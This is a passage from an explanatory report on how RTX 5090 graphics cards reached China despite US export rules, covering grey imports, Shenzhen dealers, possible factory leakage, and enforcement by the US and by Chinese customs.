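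Many of the yuan figures in Chinese headlines from 2026 are conversions of foreign prices, so they can also mislead. The "33,000 yuan" in one of 黑白's headlines was the lowest price in Germany, €4,250. 青山's "nearly 70,000 yuan" was the American price of $9,000, converted incorrectly. At the exchange rate the article used for other cards, $9,000 is about 60,000 yuan.

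## How the cards reached China and what was done to stop them

The simplest way to get an RTX 5090 into China was to buy one abroad and carry it home, and some Chinese buyers tried this in the first days of sales. On 31 January 2025, the Taiwanese channel SET News filmed a queue outside a computer mall where people had waited for days, some with beds. The channel interviewed two visitors from China, according to T0@st. One had arrived the day before and said he didn't want the cut-down RTX 5090D. The other hoped to pay the Taiwanese shop price because scalpers in China were charging at least double.

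Both men talked as if they were buying for themselves, although a reseller would have had little reason to admit to reselling on television. TweakTown described such trips as a source of cards for resale in China, but said most people hoping to buy one went home without it. The evidence from Tokyo is weaker. A shop in Akihabara, the city's electronics district, held a lottery for the new cards, and the crowd became unruly. The claim that some of those people came from China is based on social media posts.

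The Zotac card listed on a Chinese marketplace a few days later is better evidence that cards were crossing borders. Harukaze5719, a South Korean hardware enthusiast, found the listing, and the card's Korean warranty sticker shows it was meant for the South Korean market. T0@st suggested that a tourist might have bought it in a Korean shop. But nobody traced the card, and a Korean distributor could just as well have sold it to an exporter.

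About four months after the launch, some Japanese shops tried to stop foreigners from buying cards to resell. They first refused tourists the usual exemption from Japan's 10 per cent sales tax, and when that didn't work, they began refusing to sell to them. TechSpot described a Chinese-language sign in an Osaka shop saying that it would not sell the RTX 5090 or RTX 5080 for use outside Japan. Wccftech's *Tourists Apparently Cannot Buy NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, RTX 5080 In Japan* reported that customers had to show at the checkout that they lived in the country, and suggested that some would get round this check. The shops wanted to keep scarce stock for local customers, not to enforce the American rule, which allowed anyone to ship the RTX 5080 to China.

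### Dealers and middlemen

The most detailed account of the trade comes from GamersNexus, an American channel that reviews computer hardware. Its editor, Steve Burke, spent three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan for a film released in August 2025, and the channel published the script as an article in December.

Burke explained his method in ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*. An old Reuters article led him to Vinci Chow, who builds AI servers for the economics department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Burke found dealers by searching the shopping site Alibaba for restricted chips by name and writing to the sellers. Many were confused by his request, but a few agreed to talk. His sources were therefore people who advertised openly and were willing to be filmed, and larger or more cautious operators may work differently.

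Much of the film is about data-centre chips and the older RTX 4090. These are the people who had something to say about the RTX 5090:

| Source | Business | On the RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop worker, Hong Kong | Sells cards to the public | Stock came mainly from Australia and Taiwan |
| Trading company, Shenzhen | Sells in bulk to other traders | Sold GamersNexus a card and offered more |
| "Vincent", Shenzhen | Buys cards to fill online orders | Easy to find in the market |
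| Vincent's cousin, Shenzhen | Sells electronic components | Local factories supplied it |
| "Mr Five", Huizhou | Reviews cooling hardware | Local factories supplied it |
| Repair shop, Zhengzhou | Repairs and modifies cards | Few came in for repair |
| "The Plug", United States | Buys used cards and sends them to China | Not worth smuggling |

Burke and Chow found RTX 5090s on open display in a Hong Kong mall. One shop labelled its cards "parallel import", another term for a grey import. The cheapest cost a little over $3,000, close to the American average at the time. A Founders Edition cost about $4,600.

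The shop worker knew which countries the cards came from but not how they travelled. He also said he could order large numbers of the cards from mainland China, sometimes for less than the price of an RTX 5090D. Some cards were therefore moving from the mainland to Hong Kong, the opposite of the route most accounts of smuggling describe.

GamersNexus then wired $3,289 to the Shenzhen trading company for an RTX 5090 and collected the card from the company's office. The card had come from a warehouse in Hong Kong. The $3,289 is an actual sale price from a period when Chinese hardware news gave no prices. It falls within the range that Wccftech's comparison with the V2 implied for August.

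The company usually sold to other trading companies, so it knew few smugglers or end users. Vincent worked on a smaller scale, keeping little stock and walking to the nearby electronics market whenever an order came in. Burke's team found warehouses full of graphics cards in cartons, including a couple of RTX 5090s, on the upper floors of a market building before someone asked them to stop filming.

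Several sources believed cards entered China one at a time. Burke had come across a Chinese expression for this, "ants moving house" (蚂蚁搬家). Chow had heard of students who bought a card at an American shop and took it home to sell. He doubted a customs officer would recognise the model or care about it.

### Where the cheap cards came from

The film's only smuggler avoided the RTX 5090. The Plug, a Chinese citizen, drove around the western United States with a test bench in the back of his Prius and paid $2,000 for any working RTX 4090. He made just under $300 on each, before paying for petrol and hotels. He told GamersNexus that an oversupply in China was pushing RTX 5090 prices down so fast that he would lose money sending them there, and that he could do better selling them to Americans.

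GamersNexus traced a chain from an American seller to a Chinese user, but the first step is undocumented for the RTX 5090. The prices support The Plug's account. The card in Shenzhen cost only about $240 more than the average American price of roughly $3,050, and that difference would have had to cover travel, the middlemen's cut and the risk of arrest. Traders selling in volume must have bought for less, either close to the list price or from somewhere other than shops.

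Mr Five and Vincent's cousin both said that Chinese factories supplied the card. This is plausible because board partners assemble many RTX 5090s in China. The chip comes from Taiwan, and a factory on the mainland solders it to a circuit board and adds a cooler. A card sold unofficially from such a factory would never have been imported.

Yeston, a Chinese manufacturer that doesn't make RTX 5090s, showed GamersNexus how its production lines work, and the visit persuaded Burke that a factory could supply cards to the grey market. Nvidia knows how many chips it sells to each partner but doesn't necessarily track the finished cards. Factories also have faulty boards, and a skilled workshop can recover the chip and memory from them. One unnamed factory said that Nvidia's rejects sometimes stayed in China this way. However, a board partner that Nvidia caught selling RTX 5090s in China could lose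 its supply of chips, and GamersNexus didn't identify any partner that had sold them there.

There is less evidence of RTX 5090s made from salvaged parts. Law (2025) wrote in *Gamers Nexus Investigation Reveals Sprawling AI GPU Black Market Operation In China* that shops were recovering RTX 5090 chips from broken boards, but the card the Zhengzhou shop rebuilt on camera was an RTX 4090. The shop said it saw few RTX 5090s because they were scarce, though a card released only months earlier would probably need few repairs anyway.

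### The pallets of October 2025

In October 2025 a Reddit user posted a photograph that seemed to show the trade on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *MSI fervently denies RTX 5090 sales in China* described hundreds of boxed cards on unattended pallets in a street, supposedly in China. *MSI*, an article on the German site heise online, reported five pallets. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's "Banned" RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China*, identified boxes from MSI and Gigabyte and noted that they lacked the "V2" label of the version then legal for export.

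MSI (2025) responded on 15 October that it had never sold the RTX 5090 in China. In the version of its statement that heise online quoted, it called the cards "unauthorized parallel imports". It also said it had used serial-number records to trace such cards mainly to overseas retail markets, from which distributors or resellers had brought them into China.

MSI had an obvious reason to deny supplying the cards, since unlicensed sales to China could have violated American export law. It published no serial numbers, and its use of "mainly" allows for other sources. It also did not say it had traced the pallets in the photograph. Serial numbers would be hard to read through shrink-wrap from across a street, so its records probably concerned other cards found in China.

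The only evidence that the pallets were in China is the Reddit user's claim. According to heise online, MSI didn't dispute that the picture was genuine, but it could have been taken elsewhere. Even if the street was in China, the cards may have been leaving the country, since MSI does much of its manufacturing on the mainland. The picture also doesn't show who was buying the cards. Zuhair thought they would probably go to AI users and mentioned Malaysia and Singapore as common transit countries, but he based this on what was already known about the trade.

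The August video of a factory converting RTX 5090s for servers is stronger evidence of bulk supply, because the location and purpose of the cards are known. 3DTested identifies the owner as a Shenzhen company called "CT" and describes stacks of retail boxes from Zotac, Palit and Inno3D, with the packaging and protective film still in place.

The boxes also suggest, though weakly, that CT bought finished retail cards from distributors or shops, as MSI said of its own cards. A manufacturer secretly supplying this workshop could have saved money by leaving out the cooler and the box, since the workshop would only remove them. A factory could still have sold some of its normal output on the side.

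### Selling in the open

RTX 5090s were easy to find in Chinese markets because selling them there broke no Chinese law. Burke told ChinaTalk that Vincent had asked him whether the card was banned. When Burke said yes, Vincent was puzzled, since anyone could buy one in the market.

In May 2026, a third-party seller briefly listed the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 on JD. The listings looked like JD's own, and some people took them as a sign that the cards were now approved for sale in China. TweakTown reported a correction from a commentator called Zed, who said that a sale would be official only if it came from Nvidia's own store on JD. The United States had recently cleared ten Chinese companies, including JD, to buy the H200 data-centre chip, but that approval didn't cover the RTX 5090.

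A buyer's main loss was the manufacturer's warranty. MSI said it would not repair grey imports in China or give their owners technical support, and warned that previous owners might have tampered with the cards. The Hong Kong shop worker said a faulty RTX 5090 had to go back to the region it came from. Some shops advertised a three-year "Hong Kong warranty", which Chow took to mean that the shop itself promised to help.

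Losing the warranty on a card that cost over $3,000 is a serious drawback for a gamer, but less so for a workshop that is about to take the card apart. Chow's suppliers of data-centre cards made up for the missing warranty by promising to replace faulty cards themselves, and an RTX 5090 dealer could do the same.

Nvidia said in August 2025 that "any diverted products would have no service, support or updates", and that it sold mainly to well-known partners, who helped it comply with the export rules. The threat to withhold updates is weak for a gaming card, because anyone can download Nvidia's GeForce drivers without proving where they bought the hardware.

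### American enforcement

No known American prosecution from 2025 was about the RTX 5090. The closest case became public on 5 August, when the Justice Department announced the arrest in California of two Chinese nationals accused of sending AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. GamersNexus reported that the court papers listed the RTX 4090 as well as the H100, a data-centre chip, so prosecutors were willing to pursue people over gaming cards. Two other large cases that year, in Florida in November and in Texas in December, centred on data-centre chips such as the H100 and H200.

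*RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme* (Connor, 2026) covered an October 2026 case against the chief executive of EarthMade Computer, a Californian company. Prosecutors allege that the executive used false paperwork to smuggle Nvidia servers worth over $300 million to China. The alleged conduct dates from 2023 and 2024, before the RTX 5090 went on sale, so the case isn't evidence of trade in that card unless the indictment also describes later shipments.

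American prosecutors can do little about the dealers in Shenzhen. The US government can put a Chinese company on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to it, but GamersNexus pointed out that this hardly hurts a trader whose customers and suppliers are all Chinese. The authorities therefore have to catch a shipment in the United States or in a cooperating country such as Singapore, where police arrested several people over Nvidia chips in early 2025.

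When Nvidia publicly disputed claims of large-scale smuggling, it pointed to machines much bigger than the RTX 5090, which fits in a backpack. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack.

In July 2026 Nvidia reportedly reduced the number of its authorised customers in Asia. In October, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials had found gaps in the company's checks. Tighter checks on corporate customers could stop a distributor from diverting pallets of cards, but would not affect cards bought in shops.

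In October 2026 the American chain Micro Center reportedly began asking buyers for identification and a pledge not to export their purchase. A smuggler can sign a false pledge or send a friend to the shop. But prosecutors usually have to prove that an exporter broke the law knowingly, and a signed pledge would make it harder to claim ignorance of the rule in court.

### Chinese customs

Chinese customs officers had no duty to enforce the American rule, but they had their own reasons to stop graphics cards. Hong Kong is a free port, while the mainland charges 13 per cent value-added tax on imports. Traders who carry cards over the border without declaring them avoid this tax and break Chinese law. GamersNexus found a Hong Kong customs notice about an earlier case in which officers stopped a van carrying 70 undeclared graphics processors and 280 kilograms of live lobsters. The maximum sentence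 for such smuggling is seven years.

In autumn 2025 China stepped up inspections at its main ports as part of an effort to reduce its dependence on American chips. The Financial Times reported in October that officers were looking for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two chips made for China that the Chinese government wanted companies to stop buying. Gaming cards weren't the main target.

The reported refusal of the RTX 5090D V2 came the following May. Tom's Hardware reported that by June 2026 servers built around the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, had tripled in price in China to as much as $82,000. Measures against other chips were therefore adding to demand for rebuilt gaming cards, including RTX 5090s already in the country.
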